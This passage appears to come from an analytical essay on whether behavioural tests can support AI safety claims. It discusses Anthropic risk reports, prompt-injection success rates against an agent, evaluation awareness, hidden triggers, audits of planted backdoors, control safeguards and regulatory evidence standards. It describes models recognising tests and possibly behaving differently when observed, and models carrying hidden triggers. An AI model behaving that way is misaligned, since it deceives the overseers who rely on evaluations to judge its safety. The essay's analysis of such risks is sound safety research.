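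In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns on social media. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated users. These are fair reasons not to conclude either that the model can manipulate real people or that it can't, so the case for releasing it has to rest on other evidence, such as the refusals of the fully trained version.

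A failure rate also depends on the attacker. Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In the same 40 coding scenarios, one automated attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 (the same model as Mythos 5.1, with more safeguards) in 9.26% of attempts, and a stronger one in 56.87%. In every successful attack, the system had handed the response to an older model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests from the stronger attacker without a failure. Those requests were not independent, because they were repeated attacks on the same 40 scenarios, so the rule of three can't be used to put Fable 5.1's failure rate below 0.11%.

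### From test results to a judgement of risk

The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims absence in a section heading, "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The corresponding claim in the August 2026 edition is about probability: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely".

Anthropic gives four grounds for this: experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training processes it used for these models, and its alignment assessment. The first three help to set a prior, and the assessment provides the test result. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as when a trigger is present, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, which is sensible because tests easily miss misbehaviour on rare inputs. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that context-dependent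 misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The overall verdict is a judgement about the risk, not an upper bound on it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. That seems reasonable, since the incidents were a reason to trust the arguments less.

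Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The card for the newer Mythos 5.2 reports signs of such recognition in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures come from internal readings, and a transcript counts only if the model's awareness appears to have shaped a choice. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit's results.

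### Do the rules demand proof of absence?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments now want evidence that behavioural tests can't supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and rated how much access to a model each one's accepted evidence requires. The scale runs from behaviour alone, through documentation and partial access to internals, to full access to weights and training data, and finally to verification by the state. There is an *audit gap* when the evidence requires more access than independent evaluators can routinely get.

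Seth and Sankarapu coded each of 21 instruments green if evaluators can already check the relevant claims, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not used at scale. None was entirely green. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because most of its claims concern properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. Sixteen were amber and three were red, including California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier models. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the others.

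Their coding of SB-53, one of the four, shows a problem with the argument. By their account, the law requires developers to publish a report describing their assessment of catastrophic risk, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They say the evidence it accepts requires only behavioural tests and documentation. Independent evaluators already have roughly that much access, so by their own definition there should be little or no gap. They code the law red because they take it to require claims such as the "absence of hidden objectives", but they don't list such a claim among its explicit requirements. On their description, a developer could comply with a report that doesn't settle whether the model has hidden objectives.

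The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories commit to estimating how likely and how severe each risk is. They also commit to setting criteria for which risks they will accept, judging whether the model's risks are "acceptable", and deciding on that basis whether to proceed, but none of these commitments requires proof that a hidden property is absent.

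Signatories to the code must have independent evaluators test a model unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the article, whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark results. This is a questionable bridge assumption, because a model can match another's benchmark results and still differ in a hidden property. The case for exempting a similar model therefore depends on the other evidence that the two are alike.

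Seth and Sankarapu therefore overstate what the rules demand, at least in these two cases. Their concern still applies in a weaker form. A developer who calls the risk from hidden aims acceptable has to estimate how likely such aims are, and a passed test may barely change that estimate. Readers may then think the developer's confidence comes from the test when it comes from the prior estimate.

### What Seth and Sankarapu propose

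Two of their proposals would address this. They want legal texts to state what behavioural tests can and can't establish, and to set different standards of evidence for measurable claims, such as bounds on bias, than for claims that a hidden property is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu also propose that developers who already give evaluators early access should supply evidence from inside the model. In their pilot scheme, a developer claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons. It supports the claim in three ways:

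- a probe that recognises the relevant requests from the model's activations;
- an experiment that identifies the components without which refusals drop;
- a comparison showing that this mechanism arose during safety training.

An evaluator reproduces the results in a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome, whatever it is. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95.

Seth and Sankarapu think that the probes and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full scheme is not yet feasible for the largest models. Using three methods makes it harder for a developer to pass by training a model to satisfy only one of them. The scheme covers only claims that an evaluator can check on a prepared set of examples, so the pilot would not test the kind of claim that motivated it, such as "the model has no hidden objective".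 Seth and Sankarapu accept that if internal evidence proves unreliable, governments should ask developers for narrower claims.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, take a different approach, which is to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For tests of whether an existing model has dangerous abilities, they list three:

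- the evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task itself;
- the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

They add seven more for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

Developers already state some of their assumptions about what test scores show. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, a test built from real engineering problems at the company. It counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that the model can't replace them. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. It published its reasons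 for both decisions, so outside experts can examine them.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators can try to match what a malicious user would know and do. They see no current way to justify them for models that act on their own, partly because a model might find ways to cause harm that no person has considered. They propose that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions very probably hold. By their own assessment, this rule would stop development of any high-risk system whose safety case relies on evaluations to rule out autonomous harm. A regulator could require the list of assumptions without adopting the rule, and the list would be useful even if some of the assumptions had no justification.

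### Safety arguments in place of proof

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Its supporters point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also work without proof that faults are absent. Airliners carry flight software even though Butler and Finelli's calculations, described earlier, showed that tests could not establish the reliability required of it. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know more about how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. A chatbot has no such limit, because users can type anything.

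That reply weakens the comparison but doesn't show that a safety case needs proof of absence. A developer can also argue from *control*, meaning safeguards designed to limit harm even if the model has a hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu accept this as a complement to evidence about the model itself. Anthropic's August report uses this approach too, since several of its claims concern whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from a misaligned model.

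A safety case can still make weak evidence look strong. Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence than the one for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It says this hardly affects its overall confidence, because several other arguments support the same conclusions. But how much those arguments add depends on whether they fail independently. The separately written versions of a program described earlier did not fail independently. A rare trigger could escape both the tests and everyday use, and so make several arguments fail together.

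### Rewording "the model has no hidden trigger"

This sentence covers every possible input, so no feasible behavioural test supports it for a general-purpose model. A developer could replace it with a statement like this one, in which the figures are invented:

> We randomly sampled 300,000 of the prompts that users sent in October and ran version 3.1 once on each. Our judge flagged none of the responses. We are 95% confident that version 3.1 misbehaves on fewer than one in 90,000 prompts from this source. This assumes that the judge flags at least 90% of bad responses and that the model behaves no better in tests than in use.

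The zero-failure bound puts the rate of bad responses at no more than one in 100,000, or one in 90,000 if the judge catches only 90% of them. The developer can estimate that 90% by giving the judge examples of bad responses, though the judge may do worse on kinds that nobody thought to include. To apply the result to November, she also has to assume that users send similar prompts and that nobody updates the model. Even then, a model that answers a billion prompts a day could misbehave about 11,000 times daily.

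This statement says almost nothing about a trigger that no user typed in October. For that, the developer can offer a judgement with its grounds:

> Before the audit, we put the chance of a planted trigger at 1%, because few people could alter the training data. Our auditors found 12 of the 20 triggers that colleagues had planted in other models, and none in this one. We now put the chance at 0.4%.

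The last figure follows from Bayes' rule if clean models always pass and a real trigger would be as easy to find as the planted ones. Readers who disagree with the 1% can substitute their own.

She can also truthfully claim absence if the claim is narrow enough. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and she fixes the model's random choices. She puts each token in front of each of 100 harmful requests and checks that the model still refuses. That takes five million queries, or 83 minutes at a thousand queries a second. If the judge makes no mistakes, she can then state that no single token placed before any of these requests makes this version of the model comply. The same check for every pair of tokens would take almost eight years.
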